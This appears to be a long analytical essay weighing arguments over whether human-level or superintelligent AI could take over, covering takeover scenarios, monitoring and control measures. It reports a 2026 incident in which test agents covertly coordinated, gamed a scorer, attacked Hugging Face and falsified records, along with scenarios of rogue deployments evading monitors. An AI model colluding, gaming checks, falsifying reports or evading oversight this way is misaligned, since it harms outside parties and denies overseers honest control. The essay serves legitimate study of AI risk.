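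The case against Ricón is weaker still on motive. At the end of the Nintil essay, he says the restricted scenario seems likelier to him than a sudden leap to nanobots. He expects gradual progress through specialised systems, which needn't end in catastrophe if society is robust. In 2022 he also thought the leading models of the day were most likely safe to scale up. Someone using a modest argument as cover for an alarming one wouldn't write that. He does understate his premises by calling the scenario free of "sci-fi" when it includes a planner that outclasses any human, but he lists his assumptions beside that label, so readers can correct it.

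The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, is the natural campaigning group to test, because their book became the subject of the charge. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* gives the motte as the book's central sentence, that if anyone anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on earth will die. Most sceptics would call that the bailey. The post's concern is that people who accept the sentence will find they have also signed up to Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking, or to a huge and clumsy regulatory apparatus. But it credits MIRI with saying fairly consistently what else it wants, including that countries should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres, though it allows that MIRI's people aren't always at their best.

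People who make the strong case don't usually pretend that it rests on human-level AI, either. *The Problem*, a MIRI essay arguing for extinction risk, traces the extreme danger to the fact that AI progress "doesn't stop at human-level capabilities". On this evidence MIRI isn't guilty of a motte-and-bailey, even if its claims are far too strong, because it states them openly and doesn't retreat to weaker ones.

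The Superintelligence Statement is harder to judge. Ball complained that its supporters would treat a widely shared sentence as a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly over the technology, and so create "a false appearance of consensus". To prove this, he would need to show the organisers citing the signatures in support of such a monopoly, but he offered only a prediction. Signatories who want only what the sentence says have done nothing wrong.

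A movement can still end up with a motte-and-bailey even if none of its careful members argues that way. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes an account of "hedge drift", in which a claim's author adds caveats and the people who repeat it drop them. The bold version spreads while the author holds only the cautious one, so nobody has to switch positions. This could easily happen to Karnofsky's claim. "Human-level AIs could defeat us if they were hostile, numerous and willing to cooperate" turns into "even human-level AI would wipe us out", and a supporter who meets resistance can then send the sceptic a link to the careful essay. The post argues that people who campaign on simple statements should admit this risk and push against it, and that wary sympathisers should give them some leeway, within limits.

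The best documented exchange of this kind is the 2013 thread about nanotechnology. Commenters answered leplen by widening the claim beyond nanobots, which made it easier to defend, and in 2022 Yudkowsky was still giving nanotechnology as his usual example. Together, these look a little like Shackel's group doctrine. But the commenters who fell back on the wider claim weren't the ones who kept telling the nanobot story. Yudkowsky kept telling it, and he had defended the bailey itself on that thread.

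## Skeptics who reject the modest version too

A reader can accept that Karnofsky's argument contains no trick and still think it is wrong. leplen thought that outsiders dismiss AI risk because the usual story sounds like science fiction. Karnofsky and Ricón wrote stories that sound much less like it, but some skeptics object to those too. They doubt that thinking well, whether at human level or far above it, would give an AI system control over very much. The modest version depends on that step, as Bostrom's does.

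### From ability to power

One critic responded to Karnofsky's essay, a 2022 list by Yudkowsky of reasons to expect catastrophe, and a scenario by Ajeya Cotra in which copies of one AI scientist speed up research until people lose control. The three assume different levels of intelligence, but the critic thinks the differences don't matter here because all of them take for granted that the AI can do science quickly, develop new weapons and get large numbers of people to work for it. The critic doesn't call any of this impossible, but says that advocates don't explain how it would happen or how long it would take.

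A fuller alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they think it doesn't matter whether those capabilities are humanlike or superhuman. They focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and describe a chain from capability to power to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence, they say, have given up on keeping power from a capable enough system and concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the system from gaining that power.

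The argument is little more persuasive to these skeptics when it assumes a less capable AI. Karnofsky and Bostrom differ over how capable an AI the argument needs to assume, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the next step, from capability to a successful takeover. They think that p(c), the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds, is low at human level and stays low well beyond it.

They also compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people working without it, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be the more intelligent side. They think few real tasks are like chess, which machines win easily because it rewards fast calculation. When a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and keep control of the rest. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting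 events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits what anyone can achieve at either task, and that skilled people are already near the limit.

If they are right about forecasting, Ricón's planner loses much of its advantage, because doing a century of planning in a year helps less when the plan rests on guesses about what governments will do. Ricón shares some of their doubts about prediction, but he quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that a slight edge can decide a contest. An athlete can win by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1 percent a year can make a fortune. This is a good reply for the stage at which AI copies earn money, since they would make thousands of small bets, but a weaker one for the takeover itself, which the copies might get only one chance to attempt.

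The prediction about persuasion is hard to check with the usual tests because they ask little of subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a study in which some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could lose a £20 bonus to charity. Someone recruiting helpers for an AI headquarters would have to ask for much more.

The critic's doubts about research apply to Karnofsky's third step, in which copies of the AI find ways to run more copies. Academics publish over a hundred times as many articles a year as they did about seventy years ago, but science and the economy don't clearly advance any faster. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests to the critic that the field had plenty of researchers but lacked data or the right earlier ideas. AlphaZero learned Go in about a day by playing against itself, but a scientist can't learn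 how cells work that way. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more.

The publication figures could also mean that each advance takes more work than the last, and that progress stayed steady only because research increased a hundredfold. Extra researchers would then still help, but with diminishing returns. A reader replying to the critic added that costs in many industries fall predictably as people put in more effort, and that AIs which think and communicate faster would also accumulate ideas faster. So the critic has a good case that research by AI copies would not explode, but a poor case that it would make little difference. Karnofsky can accept the first point because his argument doesn't need an explosion.

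### Chips, factories and hired hands

Karnofsky's copies and Ricón's planner both run on hardware that people build, power and repair. Ricón grants that without nanotechnology his AI must eventually give orders to people and plausibly build robots. In the Nintil essay he also argues that securing the right data centres would secure most of the computing power that matters, even if 99.99 percent of personal computers were insecure. One of his reviewers sent him a simulation in which training large models over the internet was only 1.3 to 3.5 times slower than usual, and the slowest arrangement spread the chips over eight cities on three continents. Distance between chips is therefore a modest obstacle for a rogue system, which would have more trouble getting the chips.

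The critic takes the point about physical things much further. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out, and a semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Such projects need precise machinery, raw materials, repeated tests and know-how that comes only from doing the work, and a hostile AI would need all of this without anyone interfering.

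A simple formula shows what is at stake. If some of a project is thinking and the rest is building and testing, then

total time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + physical time.

The table applies this to a project that takes ten years today, using Ricón's figure that AI thinks 100 times faster than a person. The shares are invented.

| Share of the ten years that is thinking | With thinking 100 times faster | If the AI also needs only half the building and testing |
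|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | about 5 years | about 2½ years |
| 80 percent | about 2 years | about 1 year |
| 95 percent | about 7 months | about 4 months |

Faster thinking alone can't reduce a project's total time below the time its physical work takes. The critic in effect puts weapons projects near the top of the table.

The reader who replied to the critic was arguing about the last column. Speedrunners finish video games far sooner than good ordinary players, even without exploiting bugs, because they know exactly what to do. Similarly, a very intelligent system could choose its experiments so well that it needed few of them, and it would have to do this for only one of many powerful technologies. The reader expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots to take between a day and five years. But the reply depends on intelligence so great that the gap between a genius and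 an average person is negligible by comparison. It defends Yudkowsky but does not help Karnofsky, whose copies would need about as many tests as human engineers do. On weapons development, then, the modest version is harder to defend than the strong one.

Ricón doesn't have this problem, because he gave up radically new weapons, and Karnofsky could do the same. Both would then rely more heavily on human help. Napoleon and Hitler won followers through personal presence, oratory and a record of success, and the critic finds it much less clear that text or video could inspire such loyalty. A human front man would have the AI at his mercy. If the AI relied on bribes, governments could freeze its bank accounts, and if it held territory, other countries could blockade it. The critic also observes that Vladimir Putin already has a state and an army and still has great trouble imposing his will.

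The reader answered that history has many powers behind the throne, who ruled through loyal officials, although the officials sometimes rebelled. An AI would learn to manage people from reading the whole internet and chatting with millions of users. The example of Putin also works against the critic, because a dictator depends completely on other people's labour, for food and electricity as much as for soldiers, yet many dictators die in office. Workers who could bring down a regime by all stopping at once usually don't, since each of them has more to fear from acting alone. So if AI systems need people, refusal would work if enough people joined in, but that doesn't show that people could organise it, and they would have to know what they were refusing.

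AI systems could also avoid needing machines of their own. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Cotra expects that the leading systems will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" within about six months, meaning a hidden and lasting group of AI processes inside an AI company. The group could weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models, and gain control of the company as staff hand over more of their work. Governments and armies might by then depend on the same systems. In a commenter's step-by-step outline of her scenario, people keep supplying the computing power throughout, which answers the argument from dependence. The company buys the chips and pays for the electricity for its own reasons.

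Cotra's path removes the need for Karnofsky's headquarters, but it relies on an assumption he had dropped, that each new model is more capable than the last. She expects this progress to be extremely rapid. A group of systems that stayed at human level would have to hide from staff whose own tools kept improving. She also covers the last step, from controlling a company to controlling a country, in one sentence. Any debate about that step would have to be about military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out of their analysis, so the two sides have not yet addressed each other on it.

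Not all skeptics rely on arguments about hardware, either. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and that rival states can match the leading systems within months. They were arguing against attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands. But if governments can't deny advanced AI to a determined state, they may also be unable to deny chips to a rogue AI that such a state shelters.

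Ordinary industry will provide some of the evidence. If firms that use AI for all their design work still need years to build a chip plant or show that a drug works, the critic is right about the delay. If those times fall to months, most of the delay was time spent thinking. A developer could test Cotra's claim more directly by having one team secretly plant a harmless unauthorised process in its systems and seeing how long the others take to find it.

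### Whether separate systems would act together

On coordination, Karnofsky offered little more than the remark that similar training might produce similar goals. A skeptic could reasonably reply that a million copies doing a million different tasks have no common cause. People had made AI systems cooperate, but that did not show that the systems would do so on their own. In May 2026, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for about $916. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, objected that the "single prompt" behind it ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted that teams of agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task without getting stuck. But Google's engineers had given each agent its role, and had added an agent to prevent cheating after an earlier run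 in which the agents appeared to cheat.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to keep them apart. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another and organised themselves, and a large group went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

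| What METR counted | Figure | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the main message board | About 1,200 | A small part of the tens of thousands launched |
| Messages and files they sent | Over 70,000 in under a week | A small fraction of the communication is missing from the data |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | Some may have taken part only briefly |
| Share that joined, among 533 agents already established on the board | Over 90 percent | These agents had already chosen to cooperate |
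| Transcripts in which agents falsified the record of their actions | About 7 percent | Small tests, and METR expects that it missed some |

The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task. The testers had unintentionally set many such tasks, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually stuck on one. Within a few hours, over fifty agents were on the board, and they soon began working together to trick the automatic scorer into passing them all. One agent became a coordinator and, in its active periods, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of thirty agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents developed conventions for claiming jobs and halting each other's, and some risked their own tasks on experiments to get information for the others.

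METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

This is strong evidence against one skeptical position, that separate copies would have no reason or no ability to work together unless somebody organised them. Karnofsky's 2022 remark that AIs could simply write to each other describes what happened fairly well, though it sounded glib at the time. The work also continued beyond individual agents, with a later agent taking over as organiser from the board's founder.

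The incident is much weaker evidence for the coordination that a takeover requires. All the agents ran on OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show whether systems from rival companies would cooperate. The tests had given them the same problem, and agents are more likely to share an interest in beating a scorer than in overthrowing humanity. Some agents also gave up little by sacrificing themselves. Recruiting agents looked for others with little budget left, and told one that its run had no scoring value to lose. By the end of the period, the agents had found no general way past the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI never carried out the check they had spent days trying to get around, so the answers they had worked out in the first hours would have passed. METR says it is difficult to tell how much the cooperation helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

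Activity on the board collapsed after a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped. They were running on someone else's machines and had no way to continue once the runs ended. This is a small example of the physical dependence that skeptics cite in their argument.

Secrecy is the largest difference between this incident and Karnofsky's scenario. A single informer can expose a conspiracy, while an open project can go ahead without the few who stay out. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had a 0.1 percent chance of alerting a person, independently of the others. The chance that none of them did would be 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30 percent. With the 7 million copies that OpenAI's hardware might have supported in 2025, it would be practically zero. But copies of one model are not independent, and if training has left the model unwilling to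 report its peers, running more copies adds no informers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on LessWrong, at least one agent concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part. Refusing falls short of alerting a person, but it shows that agents from the same tests did not all behave alike.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. A reader on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash.

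Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes that compared with the cheating people knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She points to its scale, the agents' cooperation, the ambition of their aims and their deceptiveness. The percentage is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for measuring the remaining distance. One of her commenters described the incident more plainly, saying the systems were trying very hard to complete a task and found it useful to communicate and hide things. The two readings are closer than they appear, because if trying hard at a task is enough to produce a coalition of hundreds, AI systems don't need a grievance against humanity to form one. But a coalition of that kind should break up when its members' tasks conflict, whereas Karnofsky's would have to hold together until the takeover was complete.

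Researchers could test Karnofsky's assumption by putting agents from rival developers in one environment, giving them conflicting tasks, and giving each an easy way to report the others to a person. If the agents still worked together against their instructions and didn't report it, the assumption would look sound. If they reported each other or went back to their own tasks, his version of the argument would lose most of its force, whatever else human-level AI could do.

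### Defenders who have AI too

Better AI helps defenders as well as attackers, unless the AI systems used for defence are part of the plot, as Karnofsky supposes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI often favours the defender. Their example is the phishing email, a fake message that tricks someone into giving up a password. A request for help with a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so training models to refuse is of little use. The defences that work are filters, browser warnings and staff training, which people developed over decades against human attackers. These would also protect a company from a scheming AI, and AI can strengthen them.

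Software flaws are the best current example. The security specialist Bruce Schneier reports on his blog, Schneier on Security, that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them. Schneier expects such repairs to become a normal part of writing software and to make it much more secure, but he also expects large numbers of attackers to use newly found flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, repair it and get the repair to every user, while an attacker only has to find it. A browser that updates itself is therefore much easier to protect than an old machine in a factory.

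For AI systems that work inside a company, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends ordinary engineering: give a system only the access its job requires, make its actions reversible, stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit, and use simpler, more reliable AI to monitor more capable but less reliable systems. It advises against having a person approve every decision, because that person soon starts approving everything without checking, or the firm loses out to a less careful rival. It also argues that no organisation hands important decisions to a system before it has behaved well in less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly, for example, would not be trusted with further tasks. The essay acknowledges that a system could behave well until it had enough power, but treats such deception as an engineering problem in which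 defenders have the advantage of being able to examine the system's internals.

In their May 2026 newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan separated two arguments that readers often confuse. They expect AI to change jobs slowly because firms are slow to reorganise. An attacker, they say, doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, so their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on whether society invests in resilience. They blame a sclerotic federal government for how little the United States has invested so far. If this continues, they expect policymakers to resort to harsher and less effective controls.

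The clarification matters because slow adoption would delay only one of Karnofsky's two scenarios, the one in which companies run enormous numbers of AI workers. It would not protect against the other, in which a single escaped copy quietly multiplies, because that copy would act like a criminal and would not need companies to adopt it. Against that copy, the skeptics' case depends entirely on defence, which they themselves say governments have neglected.

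Several writers reject the whole outlook. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of forecasters, disputes, among other claims, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment (giving systems the right aims). oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but like the claim that skeptics only dislike the sound of nanobots, it doesn't address whether a bank's fraud controls would stop an AI.

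The July incident is awkward for the idea that systems prove themselves step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a system that fails an early trial does little harm, but here a test led agents to attack an outside company, Hugging Face. METR, citing a presentation by OpenAI, adds that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack. A commenter on Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no internet connection. Narayanan and Kapoor could ask the same, since they recommend this kind of precaution. But their argument also depends on companies taking such precautions, and one of the best-resourced AI developers in the world had not managed to.

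The defenders had some successes. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the attack began, although the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued afterward. People also used AI against AI in the investigation. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the tests, read more transcripts than a few people could have covered in six days. It found 96 with falsified records but missed others, including some by the agent that had founded the message board. METR attributes these misses mostly to the complexity of the falsification.

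It matters who supplies the defenders' AI, because copies of one model can make the same mistakes. Suppose three monitors each miss one bad action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action only once in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three miss one in ten, and the second and third monitors add nothing. Karnofsky's stipulation that the defenders' AIs join the attackers is the extreme case, in which the monitors notice every bad action but don't report any.

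Developers could measure this by setting monitors from their own company and from a rival to watch agents that are trying to misbehave, and comparing how often each kind fails to report them. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, like the risk in early 2025 that the asteroid YR4 would hit the earth. Astronomers put the chance at about 2 percent, but the asteroid was always either going to hit or not, and further observation settled which. If the uncertainty about misalignment is of the same kind, tests like these are the observations that would help resolve it. Finding that monitors reliably report other copies of themselves would strengthen the skeptics' case.

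## How writers who expect superintelligent takeover see it

Writers who expect a superintelligence to take over mostly accept Karnofsky's claim that a vast, hostile population of human-level AIs would be dangerous, but they doubt that AI would stay at human level for long. If it passes through that level quickly, people who have prepared for an opponent of ordinary ability will face a superintelligent one.

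### Yudkowsky's lower-bound model

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, will kill everyone. He begins by apologizing for publishing a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He had tried several times to organize his reasons better and failed, because people have different ideas about why we would survive, each wants a different point addressed first, and some get angry when he starts elsewhere. Karnofsky and Ricón avoided this problem by addressing one kind of doubter and assuming only what that doubter would grant.

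Early in the list he claims that a capable enough AI with even limited access to the outside world could soon gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. His usual example is nanotechnology. In what he calls his "lower-bound model", the AI gets onto the internet, orders proteins from companies that make them from emailed DNA sequences, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are working for an AI to mix them. The mixture forms a crude factory, which builds better machines, which build diamondoid bacteria. The bacteria copy themselves using sunlight and elements in the air, spread around the world, and attack everyone at once. He concludes that losing to such a mind would be at least as deadly as everybody on earth dropping dead in the same second.

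Here "lower bound" means a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, since it could use any workable plan a person has thought of, or a better one. Karnofsky's claim is about how little ability a takeover needs, while Yudkowsky assumes enormous ability and works out how bad the result could be. Yudkowsky's minimum therefore doesn't help a reader who doubts that superintelligence is coming.

Yudkowsky also expects that we couldn't foresee the AI's real plan, or even understand it if we saw it. He gives the example of showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They still wouldn't know why the air came out cold, because the machine exploits a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody had discovered. Yudkowsky thinks our own minds are about as mysterious to us. In his view, we might hold our own against a superintelligence at tic-tac-toe,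 but in a contest over what people believe, it would beat us by methods that looked like magic.

Ricón rejects this kind of argument because we know roughly what the laws of physics allow. He has a point about weapons, since people in the thirteenth century didn't know the relevant law and we mostly do. But people can know a law for decades without noticing what it makes possible, and nobody knows laws of persuasion comparable to those of physics. The air conditioner example therefore supports Yudkowsky's view of manipulation more than his view of machinery.

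His minimum also requires the plan to be workable, so it matters whether anyone could build diamondoid bacteria. The Effective Altruism Forum post that collected Carlsmith's and Torres's reactions to the phrase is mainly a computational physicist's investigation of that question. The physicist found that research on building diamond structures atom by atom had consisted mostly of computer simulations by a small group. Laboratories had managed only much simpler operations, and the work had largely stopped.

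Simulation can't easily replace the missing experiments. A complete quantum description of n electrons needs at least 2ⁿ numbers to cover every combination of their spins, so 50 electrons already need about 10¹⁵, and even a speck of diamond has vastly more than 50. Physicists therefore approximate, and small errors can matter a great deal, because the rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier E in its way:

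rate ∝ e^(−E/kT).

The typical energy of thermal motion, kT, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. If a calculation gets the energy barrier wrong by 0.1 electronvolts, a fairly ordinary error, the predicted reaction rate is wrong by a factor of about 50. A machine that has to place millions of atoms correctly needs the intended reaction to happen instead of the unintended ones nearly every time, so its designer would have to build, test and correct it.

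Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says this doubt has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted their shapes. But AlphaFold learned from a large public archive of structures that laboratories had already measured, rather than by solving the quantum equations, and nobody has a comparable archive for machines made of diamond. A superintelligence might still find a shortcut, but somebody would probably have to do many of the experiments first.

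If diamondoid bacteria are infeasible, Yudkowsky loses one workable plan for takeover, and his minimum case falls back on the next best plan. Modest scenarios such as Ricón's could provide a more secure minimum. But they describe a slower, messier defeat that would give people time to resist, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to have that time.

### How optional the nanotechnology is

Most writers on this side accept leplen's point that the danger doesn't depend on nanotechnology. The MIRI essay *The Problem*, written by Rob Bensinger with major contributions from Mitchell Howe and reviewed by Yudkowsky and Soares, sets a minimum for superintelligence without naming any technology. That minimum is equivalent to a small nation of brilliant human scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week they would do about 190 years' worth of thinking.

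None of these scientists is cleverer than a human can be, so this minimum comes close to the weak-assumption argument. It has the same elements as Ricón's company of fast thinkers, although MIRI's scientists think 100 times faster than his. Bensinger and his colleagues call it a minimum because computers might run faster still, and because digital minds might think in better ways and share what they know more easily. They use it to explain why the AI would win with better technology, as a modern army would against an eleventh-century one.

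In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues speak of 200 years of scientific progress a week. A commenter called this nonsense because progress is lumpy and depends on which discoveries come first. The essay partly anticipates the objection, granting that a car 100 times faster wouldn't let you do your shopping 100 times faster, because you would still face traffic and spend time in the shop. Building and testing would take up time in the same way, as skeptics say of weapons projects.

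To spend less time on experiments, the AI could work less like Google's software developers, who test several designs a day, and more like designers of space probes, who use careful planning and inexpensive simulations so that they need few real tests. It would also favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, since small things can run experiments, build and attack much faster than large ones. Something like nanotechnology would then be a way around the delay that skeptics point to. Microorganisms could take the place of Drexler's machines, and they are much more plausible because they already exist in nature.

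Not everyone on LessWrong thinks advocates can replace nanotechnology in the argument without weakening it. One commenter considers logistics among the most important disagreements about how fast a superintelligence could act. An army with Drexler's nanotechnology could make its supplies on the spot instead of relying on long supply chains. The commenter added that even if the technology is possible, an AI might not be able to develop it quickly enough to matter. On this view, an advocate who drops nanotechnology can still argue that AI is dangerous, but loses a good part of the reason for expecting the danger to arrive suddenly.

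### The 2013 warning about milder stories

The most careful criticism of the modest strategy came from the commenter on leplen's 2013 post who was friendly to leplen's aims but objected to choosing premises by their appeal. The commenter thought leplen and the people answering had confused winning support with seeking the truth. The commenter then considered each goal in two cases, one where leplen was right about nanotechnology and one where leplen was only reacting to how silly it sounds.

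| | leplen is right about nanotechnology | leplen is wrong about nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| **Trying to win support** | Leave it out. leplen's post belongs here. | Leaving it out is harmless if the same precautions suit both kinds of AI. If they differ, new supporters may resist the ones that are needed. |
| **Trying to find the truth** | Many LessWrong members are mistaken, and someone should show them where *Nanosystems* goes wrong. | The discussion is teaching its readers something false. |

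leplen's personal reaction was some evidence about audiences, the commenter thought, but hardly any about chemistry. leplen had also admitted a possible bias, because a materials scientist might not want to believe in a technology that would make materials science obsolete.

Another reader replied that a chemist's disbelief is some evidence. Ordinary chemical synthesis is like leplen's blindfolded lego-building, so a chemist has good reason to suspect that people who talk casually about ordering enzymes by post and soon commanding an army of nanobots are crackpots. Experts' sense of what is absurd comes partly from experience of what fails, so it is better evidence than a layperson's, though weaker than a calculation that shows where Drexler went wrong.

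The upper right box matters most for the weak-assumption argument because Ricón wants stronger ordinary defences, whereas Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI want a worldwide halt. Suppose a modest story convinces 30 listeners out of 100 and a harsh one convinces 10, and that a fifth of the first group and nine tenths of the second would support a halt. The modest story then produces 6 supporters and the harsh one 9. These figures are invented, and the result reverses if a third of the first group would support a halt. An advocate who believes the harsh story therefore can't judge the modest one only by how many people it convinces.

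The warning assumes that supporters stop thinking once an advocate has recruited them. Someone who came to worry about AI through Ricón might read further, as he recommends, and decide that he underestimates the problem. It would be fairer to say that the milder story leaves advocates with more persuading to do, and that they should know this when they use it.

### Why MIRI rejects "human-level" as a starting point

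For Bensinger and colleagues, superintelligence is the subject, and a case that stops at human level leaves it out. The first section of *The Problem* gives their reasons for thinking that AI won't stay at the level of the best human scientists for long:

- In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One program, AlphaGo Zero, went from knowing nothing to far surpassing every human player in three days.
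- Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire.
- Evolution couldn't keep enlarging the human brain, because a wider birth canal would have made it harder to walk. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.
- AI systems are software, so people can quickly redesign them, and eventually they may be able to redesign themselves.

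These writers also reject the phrase "human-level AI". They expect weak systems to be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and strong systems to be well outside the human range. If so, Karnofsky's description of a competent remote worker would never fit a real system, because by the time an AI could do everything such a worker does, it would be superhuman at much of it.

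It is reasonable to predict that AI's abilities will be uneven, but this does little harm to Karnofsky's argument, which needs systems that can do at least what a remote worker can. Extra abilities help the attackers unless the defenders gain more from them. Unevenness could also leave AI weak at things a takeover requires. One skeptical reader of the essay observed in 2025 that AI could solve Olympiad mathematics and write rap lyrics but couldn't run a McDonald's franchise. The reader thought an AI that was good at "soft" skills and bad at exercising hard power was about the best combination we could hope for.

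Ability beyond human level matters more to MIRI's account of what would follow. If superintelligence arrives soon after human-level AI, a plan for coping with the weaker systems will be out of date almost immediately. The essay reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't intervene aggressively. It gives no separate figure for the danger from systems near human level.

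Other people who worry about AI think this camp has looked too far past the present. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces roughly the first two thirds of the book to a story that people worked out on mailing lists and blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008. In that story, an AI improves itself so quickly that the process warps whatever values people tried to give it. The reviewer adds that there have been developments since 2008.

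### How able the AI in the book's story is

Yudkowsky and Soares devote part of their book to a story about an AI called Sable, made by a company called Galvanic. Sable is not superintelligent at the start, and they made it weaker than they needed to.

On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario among the plausible ones. Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable could easily have become superintelligent. The story would then have jumped from the opening of Chapter 7 to Chapter 9. The material in between is about an AI that has to manage without superintelligence. They also made Galvanic fairly careful, to give Sable a challenge.

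Sable is still well beyond the systems of 2025. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes by people who retold the story, lists two of its advantages. Sable has a more humanlike long-term memory, so it can learn things and remember them, and it performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. The retelling drops both, partly for simplicity and partly to make the point that a dangerous scenario might need only more capable versions of existing technology, not major breakthroughs. That brings the story closer to Karnofsky's, although the people who retold it stress that they aren't calling the book's choices unrealistic.

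Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page on the website, that they chose their opening because it is "plausible and easy to write". They set the story close to the present because a later one would need many invented details about the years between, and each detail could be wrong. They are applying leplen's rule about burdensome details, though leplen might still have found their story hard to persuade people with. They think the real future will be so strange that an accurate account would sound less believable, so their story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

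The same page lists other ways the story could have started. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning suddenly produces more general intelligence. In another, progress stalls for years until someone finds a better algorithm. In the last, no breakthrough ever comes. AI gradually spreads through the economy and works for longer stretches without supervision, people patch its faults as they appear, and this mostly goes well. Then, on an ordinary day, the world crosses a threshold beyond which AIs acting together could cut humans out if they tried. This last scenario is close to a summary of Karnofsky's essay. The best-known advocates of the argument that assumes superintelligence treat this more modest scenario as one of several routes to takeover.

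They rest their confidence on that multiplicity. If nearly every path ends in ruin, nobody has to know which path the world will take:

P(ruin) = sum over all paths of P(path) × P(ruin, given that path).

If there are 100 equally likely paths, each with a 90 percent chance of ending in ruin, the total chance of ruin is 90 percent. A critic who shows that one path always ends well lowers it only to 89.1 percent, so attacking the details of a single story achieves almost nothing. But the paths might share a premise. Yudkowsky and Soares say that optimistic stories usually go wrong by making AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. If all 100 paths need AI to be hard to align, and there is an even chance that it isn't, the total falls to 45 percent, no matter how many paths there are. The weak-assumption argument helps them answer the objection that AI would be powerless,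 because it gives reasons to fear even moderately capable systems, but it doesn't help them show that AI is hard to align.

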